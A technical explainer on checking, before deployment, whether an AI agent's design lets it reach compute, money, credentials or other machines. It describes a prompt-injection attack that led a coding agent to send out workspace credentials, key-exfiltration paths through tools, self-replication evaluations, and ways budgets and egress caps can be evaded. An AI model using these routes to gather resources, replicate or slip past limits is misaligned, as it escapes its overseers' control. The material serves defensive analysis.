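# Checking whether an AI agent or program can reach compute, money, credentials or the network

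## What the analysis asks, and the ideas it uses

A reachability check examines software before it is deployed to find out what it could obtain with the permissions, tools and data in its design. The software may be an ordinary program or an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that runs certain functions (tools) when the model calls them. The resources of most concern are those that would let a system grow or spread: compute (processors and servers), money, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and access to other machines. The methods come from computer security and the theory of programs, and the oldest date from the 1960s.

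An agent that helps a programmer might have two tools, one that reads files in the project folder and one that fetches web pages. The file reader cannot send data, and the page fetcher cannot access the disk. But if the folder contains a settings file with the key to the company's cloud account, the model could read the key with the first tool, then use the second to request a page from an outside server with the key added to the end of the web address. The key would then be in that server's log, and the server's owner could use it to rent machines at the company's expense. An engineer who reviewed each tool separately would find nothing wrong with either.

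Ravindran and Deochake (2026) present *ToolGuardian*, a framework for vetting agents' tools. Among the attacks they think a defence should stop is access to something sensitive followed by a connection to the outside. They tested their rules on 20 scenarios they had made themselves. The full rule set classified all 20 correctly, but performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations of tools and about whether a tool's effects match its declared purpose. These results are little evidence of how often such attacks happen in practice, but the attacks have been demonstrated on a real product. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Later that year, in his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", he described a demonstration by the security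 company PromptArmor. Its researchers put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The agent in Google's Antigravity programming environment read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through its browser.

The analysis determines what the design could obtain if every untrusted part of it behaved as harmfully as possible. A trusted component is one that the analysis assumes will behave correctly, such as the operating system. The analysis treats everything else, including the language model, as if an adversary controlled it. This makes the result independent of the model's good conduct, and does not imply that the model is malicious.

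This analysis differs from testing what a model tends to do. A tester might run the programming agent a thousand times on ordinary tasks and never see it send the key anywhere, but the path would still be there when the agent opened a malicious web page on a later run. As Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis*, testing software may reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, whereas an analysis of the program text can, with suitable approximations, cover every possible execution.

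A reachability check also differs from monitoring the agent at run time. A run-time monitor sees actual calls and can block one that looks wrong in context. For example, fetching a web page is fine for a weather query but suspect just after the agent has read a secret. Ravindran and Deochake use one stage to decide whether to admit a tool at all, whatever the task, and another to decide whether a particular call fits the current task. A reachability check belongs with the first stage, except that it examines the whole design rather than one tool at a time. Its main advantage over monitoring is that the engineer finds the path early, when moving the key out of the folder still takes only five minutes.

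### Permission and authority

Permission is what a component may do directly to a resource it holds a reference to. Authority covers every effect the component can cause, either directly or through other components. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the difference with the Unix password file. Suppose one program has no permission to read the file, but a second program does and sends the first a copy. The first program has authority to read the file even though it never had permission, and neither program has broken the system's rules.

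The programming agent is in the same position. Its language model has no network permission of its own, but it has permission to call the page fetcher, which will connect to any address it receives. The model therefore has authority to send text to any server on the internet. A review that only listed each component's permissions would miss this. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) classes every check that looks only at permissions as unsafe, even one that could foresee all the permissions a program will ever gain, because such a check misses indirect access.

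Authority depends on how components behave as well as on which components may call which others. If the page fetcher accepted only the addresses of two documentation sites, the model would still have the same permission to call it but would have far less authority. A redesign can therefore reduce the model's authority without taking away its tools.

What counts as a permission also depends on where the analyst draws the line between the platform and the programs running on it. The agent's process has permission to open network connections if the platform is the operating system, while the model has permission to call a fetcher if the platform is the layer that dispatches tool calls. Authority is the same under both descriptions, so it is what the analyst should check.

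### Ambient authority and capabilities

How much authority does a program need to copy a file? Miller and Shapiro show that the answer turns on something that hardly looks like a security matter, namely how the user tells the program which file to copy. They compare two Unix commands that have the same result:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

When the user runs `cp`, the shell passes it two file names, and `cp` has to find and open the files. Since the user might type any name, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can. With `cat`, the shell opens both files and passes them to the program already open, so the only disk access `cat` needs is permission to read one and write to the other.

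On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` runs with all the user's permissions but doesn't need them all, so an engineer could remove some without breaking it. An engineer couldn't remove any from `cp` when it is used this way. Agents' tools differ in the same way. A tool that accepts any file path as text is like `cp`, and a tool that works on one file that the surrounding software has already opened is like `cat`.

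Ambient authority is permission that code has because of who runs it, without anyone having handed it a reference. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program opens a file, it doesn't choose a credential to present. The request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Most desktop software works like this. The card game Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but Miller and Shapiro point out that it runs with all of the user's permissions and could search the user's email for something to sell without exploiting a bug.

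The alternative to ambient authority is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The open files that `cat` receives are close to this. AI researchers also use "capabilities" to mean a model's skills, which are better called abilities. Capabilities make a design much easier to check. When a component can act only through references it holds, a search for its authority can start from the list of those references. With ambient authority, the search has to start from everything the component's account can access, which on a developer's laptop tends to include cloud keys, saved browser sessions and the means to log in to other machines.

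### The confused deputy

A second problem with ambient authority is that a well-behaved program can do harm on somebody else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the story that gave this problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler opened it with its own permission and replaced the bills with debugging text.

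The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy looked for a patch, but each one he considered was inadequate. Having the compiler refuse names in the system directory would block some legitimate requests, and having it refuse only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The company added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of permissions to use, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own installation and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. In his solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file, and the user supplies a capability to the output file. A user who has no capability to the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write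 output to it.

A language model with tools is a deputy of this sort, and it is easily confused because it holds its owner's permissions while taking in web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. In the Antigravity demonstration, the model used the user's permissions to follow an attacker's instructions.

### Why permissions are only half of it

Capabilities alone don't settle what an agent or program can reach, because much access doesn't work through references that nobody can forge or copy out as text. Passwords and cloud account keys are data, and whoever reads one gains the permission that goes with it. Miller and Shapiro make the general point that knowledge, rather than permission, limits access to data, so a program that can work out which number it wants can have that number, "whether 3 or your private key".

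In 1984 the security researcher Boebert argued that capability systems cannot keep secrets from leaking. In his example, programs at the secret level could read public storage but not write to it. A public program could take its own capability to write to public storage and save it there. A secret program could then read that capability and use it to copy secrets into public storage. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only where capabilities can travel wherever data can, and that nearly all capability systems keep the two apart. This is a good defence of those systems, but Boebert's attack still works with cloud keys and web passwords, because they are strings of characters and can travel wherever data can.

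Information-flow analysis uses labels to track which data can influence which outputs. If the analyst labels the settings file secret, anything computed from it is also labelled secret. The design fails if any data with that label can reach an outside server. "Can sensitive information leak to non-trusted users?" is one of the standard questions on Møller and Schwartzbach's opening slides, and researchers have begun to ask it about agents. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) builds on these techniques to find malicious add-ons for agents. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes an analyser for agents' source code in which every node reachable from a sensitive source inherits that source's label.

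The analysis is still needed when a program is limited to a list of approved destinations. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) generated 91 malicious variants of tools and found that such a list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server. It stopped none of the 20 that hid the data in requests to an approved destination.

### Why the check has to err

No program can read every possible design and always answer correctly whether it can leak the key. Suppose a tool runs a long calculation and posts the key to an outside server if, and only if, the calculation finishes. A perfect leak checker could then determine whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved no program can do. Rice's theorem generalises this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem rules out a checker that is right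 about every design, but any particular design may still be analysable.

One can choose the direction of the mistakes. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, describe a verifier as a procedure that always finishes and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if "true" is always correct, and precise if it also answers "true" whenever the property holds. They prove a version of Rice's theorem under which a verifier for properties of this kind can be both sound and precise only when the properties are trivial, meaning that they hold for every program or for none.

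A target resource is anything the check must show to be out of reach, or within reach only up to a stated limit. A reachability check is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never passes a design that can reach a target resource. Sound checks usually rely on over-approximation, which means analysing a model of the system that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and usually some that it cannot. If the model contains no path to the cloud account, neither does the system. Nobody can list in advance what a language model will output, so the safe assumption is that it may call any of its tools, in any order, with any arguments it could construct from the data it has seen.

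The drawback of a conservative check is that it can raise false alarms by flagging paths that the real system could never follow. Suppose the page fetcher's code includes an upload function that runs only when a certain setting is on, and no version of the product turns that setting on. A check that ignores settings will flag the function and reject a harmless design because of it. Miller and Shapiro say that a conservative bound can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

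"Sound" here means only that the check misses no path. A verifier that answers "don't know" to everything is sound, as Cousot and colleagues note, and so is a safety check that rejects every design. Miller warns of a milder problem: overestimating what programs might do leads the analyst to reject many acceptable arrangements. Most of the technique goes into the hard part, which is staying sound while passing enough useful software to make the check worth running.

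### The procedure

1. List the target resources, with a limit for any that the system may use in part.
2. Build a graph of the design: components, tools, data stores, and who can call or read what.
3. Work out how far permissions can spread through the graph.
4. Track where secrets can flow, and add the permissions that each leaked secret would bring.
5. Redesign whatever fails, and run the check again.
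6. Enforce the result, so that the running system has no permissions beyond those in the graph.

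## Listing the resources a design must not reach

The analyst has to turn each target resource into a list of operations, because a program cannot check a design against the phrase "cannot acquire resources". No tool or setting in the design carries that description, but a program can find a file that holds a password or a call that creates a server.

| Resource | Operations that count | Operations that are easy to miss |
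|---|---|---|
| Compute | Creating a cloud machine; starting a job on a shared cluster | Editing the settings of an automated build, which runs whatever commands the settings contain |
| Money | Sending a payment; placing an order; signing a cryptocurrency transaction | Starting a subscription; issuing a refund; raising a spending limit |
| Credentials | Reading a password, key or browser session; issuing a new key | Adding an account to a group with more permissions; resetting a password when the agent can read the confirmation email |
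| Network spread | Opening a connection to a new host; logging in to another machine; starting a program there | Publishing a software package, which then runs on the machines of people who install it |

The list should name the specific operations of each service the design uses. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the `RunInstances` call creates a machine. If the list contained only that call, the check would pass an agent that can increase the size of an automatically managed group of machines, even though Amazon would then create the extra machines itself. A check is sound only for the operations on its list, so a missing operation can leave access undetected, just as a missing path can.

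### What evaluators have counted

Researchers who test AI models have had to be similarly concrete, since they need tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out a definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. A system meets it to the extent that it can do all of these things without help:

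- make money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) on new systems, and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and try another.

METR's definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because METR wanted to cover cases where the weights had already leaked. Most of the definition concerns things a design can withhold. Switching strategies, however, is an ability of the model, and anyone running a reachability check assumes the worst about the model's abilities anyway.

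Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks. Several of the tasks belong in the table above: finding a password on a disk, creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up an open model on an Amazon server, and obtaining a student's login by phishing. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the problem differently in April 2025. Its *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four domains: obtaining model weights, replicating onto compute, obtaining resources, and persistence. Persistence means keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control. It includes operations that an analyst thinking only about acquisition would leave out, such as setting a program to start again whenever its machine restarts.

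The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants, the number fell to 9. The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, but all failed the identity check that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives figures for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. They did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to those machines.

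RepliBench tests the steps separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to running a working copy of a model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, while GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%. The researchers told the agents to replicate. Each target had one easy vulnerability and no other defences, so the rates would be lower on well-kept servers. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three further machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first prompt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) also reports a self-replicating program that spread across a realistic test network using only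 a local model.

An analyst should therefore list an operation even if models are currently bad at it, because a design may stay in use for years and models may improve in that time. For example, AISI expected models to improve at the identity check as soon as they had better image generators.

### How one resource turns into another

The cloud key in the programming agent's settings file can be used to create machines, so if compute is on the list, the key must be too. The arrows below show the most common conversions between resources, and a double-headed arrow means the conversion works both ways.

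```
credentials <---------> money
     ^     \              ^
     |        \           |
     |           \        |
     v              v     v
other machines <----> compute
```

| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Money | A payment key sends a transfer |
| Credentials | Compute | A cloud key starts a machine |
| Credentials | Other machines | A login key opens a session on a server |
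| Money | Credentials | A paid subscription comes with an access key |
| Money | Compute | A card rents a server |
| Compute | Money | A rented machine does paid work |
| Compute | Other machines | A rented machine is itself a new host, outside the first one's network restrictions |
| Other machines | Compute | The new host's processors run the program |
| Other machines | Credentials | The new host's disk holds its owner's keys |

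The arrows in this graph lead from each resource to every other, directly or indirectly, so if a design leaves all the conversions open, an agent that obtains any one of the four can obtain the rest.

The arrow from compute to money is the weakest in practice. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent could pay for its own operation. It cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but also a benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance jobs. The arrow should still be included, because a sound check does not assume that an agent will be too incompetent to earn money.

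Converting one resource into another can take several inputs, and the list doesn't have to include all of them. To earn money by selling text, for example, an agent needs to be able to write, but it also needs a connection to a customer and somewhere to receive the payment. The design can withhold either of those, so the list doesn't have to forbid writing. The rule for closing the list is that whenever the output of a conversion is on the list, at least one of its inputs must be on it too.

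If every conversion that produces a listed item requires at least one listed input, an agent that starts with nothing on the list can't obtain anything on it. The first listed item it obtained would have to come from a conversion with only unlisted inputs, which would break the rule. This argument depends on the analyst having thought of every conversion, which no algorithm can guarantee. Once the conversions are written down, though, a program can find the ones that break the rule and prompt the analyst to choose an input to add to the list, until none remain.

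The choice of input matters because a design cannot withhold some inputs. For example, a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by generating a secret key, which is an ordinary calculation that needs no bank or network. Whoever has the key controls the money in the wallet, as Qu and colleagues note. A check cannot forbid calculation, but it can forbid the connection through which the program would send a signed transaction, so the list should include opening that connection.

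### Forbidding one resource or a combination

The simplest entry forbids an operation outright, which is right whenever the agent's job doesn't need that operation. For example, an agent that summarises documents doesn't need the call that creates machines.

Other agents need operations that are dangerous only together. A research assistant may have to read private files and search the web. Forbidding either would make it useless, so the list has to forbid the combination, perhaps by allowing only one of them in each run. The check then has to cover anything that persists between runs. If the agent can write a password to a notes file on Monday and read the notes on Tuesday, when it has web access, it still has the combination. Two agents that can message each other also have it if one can read the files and the other can search the web.

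A ban on a combination of ingredients also leaves less room for error than a ban on each one. When a design allows two of three dangerous ingredients, a single leaked credential may supply the third. If each ingredient were banned, the agent would still lack the other two after such a leak.

### What a working copy needs

Self-replication is a combination of this kind. It needs three things:

1. a host, meaning a machine that will run the copy
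2. a copy of whatever makes the system run
3. the means to keep it running, such as machine time, money or access to a model.

A design that reliably withholds any one of these resources prevents lasting self-replication. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the copy answered requests, so their results are evidence about obtaining a host and making a copy, but much weaker evidence about keeping the copy running for months.

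How much a system must copy to replicate itself depends on whether it runs its own model. A system that does needs the weights, the scaffolding and a prompt. An agent that calls a paid model service needs only its instructions and some freely available software. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, considers agents of the second kind that are built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte.

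Suppose a company limits each machine to sending out one gigabyte a day. Copying a terabyte of weights would then take 1,000 days, which leaves plenty of time to notice, but the 50-kilobyte agent could send out 20,000 copies of itself on the first day. A cap low enough to stop the agent from sending even one copy would also stop the machine from sending an ordinary photograph.

The cap may not even stop an agent that needs weights. Air and colleagues sometimes saw an agent have the new host download the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying it from the old one. Almost nothing then leaves the original machine. The agents built on Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model. This is not strictly self-replication, but it still puts a working agent on an unauthorised machine. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps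 protect secret weights, but does little to prevent replication by a system that can use a public model or a model service.

For an agent that copies only its instructions, the check should concentrate on whether it can reach a machine to host the copy and the means to run it. *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example in which a user tells her agent to copy itself, and the agent uses her cloud credentials to create a server, copies its files there and starts the new instance. The dangerous step is creating the server, which a ban on spending might not prevent because some hosting companies have free tiers.

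The copy also needs a model. If the original agent can read its own access key for the model service, it can give the key to the copy, and the owner pays for both. That key belongs on the list of credentials even though the agent uses it legitimately, and the surrounding software should keep it where the model cannot read it. A model company can cut off a copy that depends on its service, but this won't stop a copy that can switch to another provider or has a host powerful enough to run an open model.

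### Limits in place of bans

An agent that runs software tests needs machines to run them on, and one that orders office supplies has to spend money. For these the list can set a limit, such as at most $50 a day or at most four machines. (Proving that a wrapper holds the agent to the limit is a separate job, which belongs to the analysis of permissions.)

Both of these limits are looser than they look. A limit of $50 a day allows $18,250 a year. "At most four machines" may mean four in total or four at a time. In the second case, the agent can keep deleting machines and creating new ones indefinitely, and anything it has moved elsewhere stays there. The spending limit should also be compared with what a copy of the agent costs to run. Qu and colleagues cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations, so $50 a day would keep two copies running around the clock.

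A limit fails much faster if it applies separately to each copy of a program. Suppose each copy may create four machines, and every new machine runs another copy with the same limit. The first program creates 4 machines, those create 16, and those create 64, for a total of 84 after three rounds, without any program exceeding its limit. If each copy may spend $50 a day, the 84 copies could spend $4,200 a day in total.

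The remedy is to make the copies or sub-agents divide a single budget. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), the budgets of an agent's sub-agents must add up to no more than its own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) has a stricter condition that also counts what the parent spends:

parent's own spending + sum of the sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget

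An agent with $50 that spends $10 itself can give its sub-agents a total of $40. If allocations respect this limit at every level and each agent stays within its own budget, total spending cannot exceed the top agent's budget, however often the agents retry. A program can check the allocations in one pass through the graph before the first model call.

Letting a budget only shrink as agents delegate does not limit total spending, because it does not divide the budget among them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including ones on compute cost and the number of times that agents may delegate, and allows each to decrease but never increase as authority passes down the chain. Under this rule alone, an agent with a $50 ceiling could give two sub-agents ceilings of $40 each, and together they could spend $80 unless something outside the agents kept a running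 total.

An agent can exceed its budget while the system is running even if the total was divided correctly. *Agent Contracts* reports that the budgets added up properly in all 50 trials, yet one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that model services charge for) used 56,000 before the system halted it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that this system's monitor checks only between actions, so one large call can exceed the limit before anyone knows how much it used. Their design reserves the maximum a call could use before the call begins.

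Zhu and Wang also describe a failure that involves no misbehaviour. A coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A has crashed and returns A's payment to the budget as unspent. B then spends it, and A's original payment goes through after all. The system has made three payments on a budget of two. In their solution, a payment whose outcome is unknown stays charged to the budget until there is proof that it failed, no matter how long that takes. They prove that spending then stays within the limit, assuming, among other things, that every payment passes through a trusted gateway.

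An agent could get around the gateway by opening its own account. Qu and colleagues contrast copies that share a wallet, which the developer can empty, with copies that each have their own and keep whatever they earn. A limit on the shared wallet doesn't restrain copies with separate ones. A list that allows $50 a day therefore also needs to forbid opening new accounts and receiving money in any account other than the limited one. It also needs to restrict conversions between budgets, because an agent could otherwise use spare money to buy a fifth machine. Zhu and Wang require separate authorisation to exchange one kind of budget for another.

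## Building the graph from code, settings and tool definitions

The graph has three kinds of node. Components are the parts that act, such as the model, each tool and the code that runs tool calls. Data channels are places where one component can leave data for another, such as files, databases, environment variables and network connections. The remaining nodes are the target resources on the list.

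A call edge runs from the caller to whatever it calls, with a second edge for the result that comes back. A read edge runs from a channel to a component, and a write edge runs from a component to a channel. An edge for a held permission runs from a component to the resource it may use. With the arrows drawn this way, the programming agent's leak is a single path:

```
settings file --read--> file reader --result--> model

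|

call

v
             outside server <--write-- page fetcher
```

Channels need their own nodes because two components can exchange data without either calling the other. If one tool writes a log and another uploads it, a graph of calls alone would show no connection between them.

An engineer could draw the graph of a two-tool agent by hand, but a program has to extract the graph of anything larger. Any edge the program misses could be part of a path to a target resource.

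### Following calls in ordinary software

Capslock, an open-source tool that Google released in 2023, finds which privileges a program written in the language Go can reach. It starts from a list that matches functions in Go's standard library to privileges, such as reading files, using the network or running other programs. It then builds a call graph, in which every function has an edge to each function it may call, and searches for paths from the code being checked to a function on the list. For example, if a date-formatting library calls a logging package that opens a network connection, Capslock reports that the date library can use the network and shows the chain of calls.

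Code doesn't always show which function a call will run. For example, a Go function may call `Write` on a value that could be a file, a network connection or a block of memory. The graph needs an edge to every version of `Write` that the value might have, so it will include some edges that no run would follow. Capslock can't follow code written in C or assembly language, so it reports such code under separate categories instead of assuming it's harmless.

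*KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to containers, the packages in which many companies deploy software, to find which special Linux privileges a container needs. Linux calls these privileges "capabilities", but they are permissions attached to a process, not references to particular resources. The tool begins at the container's entry point, the program that runs when the container starts, because a code repository also contains tests and utilities that the container never runs.

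To find the entry point, the tool fills in the deployment templates, combines the start command in the settings with the default in the container image, and looks inside any wrapper script for the program it launches. It then matches that program to its source code and follows calls from there until it finds no new functions. Finally, it collects the requests those functions make to the operating system and looks up the privileges they require.

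The lookup can depend on a request's arguments. For example, the request `fcntl` needs an extra privilege to enlarge a pipe beyond a certain limit, but not for most other uses. Liu and colleagues had a language model derive such rules from the Linux source code. Only 77 of the 97 rules they inspected were correct, which is a good reason to check by hand anything a language model adds to the graph.

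On ten Go projects, the tool removed an average of 55% of the containers' privileges. The result depended on how it handled calls without a named target. Linking each call to every type with a matching method removed only 8% of privileges, because many spurious edges led to privileged operations. Linking only to types that the program creates removed 38%. A higher figure isn't necessarily better, since missing edges can make needed privileges look unnecessary. Liu and colleagues therefore tested three of the projects after the reduction, and all three still worked.

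A missing edge does less harm in their setting than in a reachability check. Their tool rewrites the container's settings to block every privilege it did not find a use for, so a missing edge breaks the program and somebody notices. If nobody enforces the graph, a missing edge makes the design look safer than it is.

Their method also finds only what a program uses as written, but an attacker who can run new code inside the container can use every privilege the container holds. An agent with a command-line tool can always run new code too, and the tool's source shows only that it starts a shell. The edges of any component that can run arbitrary code must therefore come from the permissions it holds.

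### Adding the model's choices

An ordinary program that sends email has a line of code that calls the email function, but an agent may not. Instead, the developer passes a list of tools to a framework, the framework describes them to the model, and the model picks one while the agent is running.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email. The two agents also share a stored session. An ordinary call graph can miss both the handover and the connection to the email tool, because the developer sets them up through options passed to the framework. The researchers' analyser recognises 143 such constructs in five frameworks and draws an edge from each agent to every tool offered to that agent.

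They then query the graph for places where a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. For a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a tool *c*, the query reports the combination (*p*, *a*, *c*) if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Data can flow from *p* to *a*, possibly through other agents or shared memory.
2. Control can pass from *a* to *c*.
3. *a* can supply the arguments of *c*.

In the example, the user's request passes through the research agent to the second agent, which can call the email tool and decide what to send. The tool requires human approval, which the graph represents as a node between the agent and the tool. The query as defined still finds the path, because the path runs through the approval node. A sound check should count it too, unless the analyst trusts the approver to catch every harmful email.

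If the analyst assumes that an adversary controls the model, the analyst does not need to check the first condition. The remaining task is to find every tool that the model can call with arguments it chooses.

Wang and colleagues ran the query on 5,399 Python projects and flagged 238. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the data path was real but ended in an operation they considered harmless, and 13 of those operations only read local files. An analyst concerned about credentials might well include those 13, since the programming agent gets the cloud key by reading a local file.

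They also examined 100 unflagged agents that had privileged tools. The query had missed a risk in nine of them, mainly because developers had attached tools at runtime or written their own wrappers. An analyser that depends on recognising frameworks can report no risk only because it doesn't recognise the code.

### Following a secret through two tools

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser that builds a graph of an agent's components and channels from its Python source code, then traces secrets through the graph. Its example is an agent with two tools. The first, `get_news`, takes the access token for a news service from an environment variable, stores it in a shared dictionary called `STATE`, and uses it to request headlines. The second, `sync_prefs`, sends the whole of `STATE` to a server that stores the user's preferences. If the model calls `get_news` and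 then `sync_prefs`, the preferences server receives the token.

```
NEWS_API_TOKEN --> get_news --> STATE --> sync_prefs --> preferences server
                      |
                      v
                 news service
```

The analyser finds tools by the markers that frameworks use to register them. Each tool includes all the code it can call, and a helper function that two tools share belongs to both. The model has its own node, which contains no code. Fixed rules identify the channels, and a language model reviews the rules and suggests more. An invented rule does no harm, because it matches nothing in the code. However, the prompt also lets the language model discard a candidate channel as a false positive, so a mistake could delete a real channel from the graph.

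Each channel starts with the label PUBLIC, INTERNAL or SECRET. The environment variable is SECRET because its name, `NEWS_API_TOKEN`, suggests a credential. `STATE` is INTERNAL, the default for shared memory, and the two network connections are PUBLIC. A language model can raise these labels but not lower them.

The analyser then processes the components in an order that puts whatever writes to a channel before whatever reads from it. When `get_news` writes the token to `STATE`, the analyser raises that channel's label to SECRET and treats the data `sync_prefs` reads from it as secret. It labels each dictionary entry separately, so the user's language setting, which is also in `STATE`, doesn't become secret.

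The analyser has to track leaked secrets and injected content separately. A web page is PUBLIC, the lowest label, so if a tool combines a page with a secret, the result is labelled SECRET, and the label doesn't show that part of it came from an untrusted source. The analyser follows the token to find leaks, and follows the news service's reply into the model's context to find injections, because instructions hidden in a headline could influence later tool calls.

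The next stage records answers to a set of questions about each component. Nineteen questions are the same for every agent, such as whether the component reads a secret or may leak one. A language model adds others specific to the agent, in this case whether a secret passes between the tools through shared state. An answer can be YES, NO, UNKNOWN or a condition that depends on another component. The analyser locks any answer that the component's own code determines, and a language model fills in the rest.

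| Question | Each tool considered alone | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does `get_news` read a secret? | YES | YES |
| Does `get_news` leak one itself? | NO | NO |
| Is `get_news` part of a relay? | NO, unless `sync_prefs` leaks a secret | YES |
| Does `sync_prefs` read a secret? | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |
| Does `sync_prefs` leak one? | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |
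| Is `sync_prefs` part of a relay? | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |

The analyser gets from the middle column to the last one by checking the conditions repeatedly. `get_news` writes a secret to `STATE`, so all three answers for `sync_prefs` become YES. Since `sync_prefs` now leaks a secret, `get_news` is part of a relay. Another round changes nothing, so the analysis has reached a fixed point and can stop. It always reaches one because there are finitely many answers and a settled answer never changes. Any condition still open at the end becomes UNKNOWN. A search of the finished graph then finds the path from the token to the preferences server.

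A reachability check needs to be stricter about two of these answers. It should treat UNKNOWN as YES, because otherwise a design could pass because the analyser failed to understand some of its code. The other answer is the NO for whether `get_news` leaks a secret. `get_news` sends the token to an outside server, and the answer is NO only because a language model judged that the news service needs the token for authentication. That judgement is sensible here, but if the token is a target resource, the analyst should list the news service as an approved destination instead of leaving the decision to a model.

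### How accurate the graph is

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public repositories, averaging about six tools each. To measure accuracy, they annotated 24 agents by hand, made up of 10 originals and 14 altered copies with planted leaks. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, falls with both false alarms and misses, and weights each type of answer equally.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
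|---|---|
| Full analyser | 0.983 |
| Analyser without its language model | 0.934 |
| Language models alone, best of 12 set-ups for each agent | 0.814 |

Most of the accuracy therefore comes from conventional program analysis. When the researchers asked language models to trace the planted leaks without it, the models usually named the right secret and destination but failed to give the full chain of calls in 40% of cases, against 7% for the full analyser. Existing analysers built for ordinary software did much worse than the full analyser. Pysa, for example, scored 0.342 on reconstructing the leaks, against 0.980. Adding the model to the graph as just another function is evidently not enough, since Pysa's score fell to 0.225 when the researchers gave it a simple stand-in for the model, in which anything that went in could come out again.

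The researchers then ran their analyser on all 43 unmodified agents. It found 123 critical paths, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code. The analyser also found about 1,800 less serious paths, but most of those were confirmed only by another language-model check, which used the same model as the analyser, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the findings.

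The graph should record every path, not just the first one found. In one of the ten agents, five separate entry points led to the same unrestricted Python interpreter, so a developer who closed one would have left four open. In two other agents, an attacker who could alter a stored file could run code as soon as the agent started, before the model made any decision. A graph of only the model's tool calls would omit these paths.

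Nobody has a complete list of the paths in the unmodified agents, so we don't know how many the analyser missed. The high scores come partly from leaks that the researchers designed, which may be easier to find than the ones developers create by accident.

Many of the analyser's defaults are cautious. Once a tool's output has affected the model's context, the analyser assumes the effect could reach every tool the model can call. It also records code meant to clean untrusted data, but never lowers a label because of it.

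The main exception is file paths built while the agent is running. The analyser can't tell which file such a path names, so it labels the contents INTERNAL, because labelling them all SECRET would produce too many false alarms. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide real leaks. The programming agent's file reader has this problem because the model supplies the path. The analyser would label the key INTERNAL when the file reader returns it, and a search for leaked secrets could miss it.

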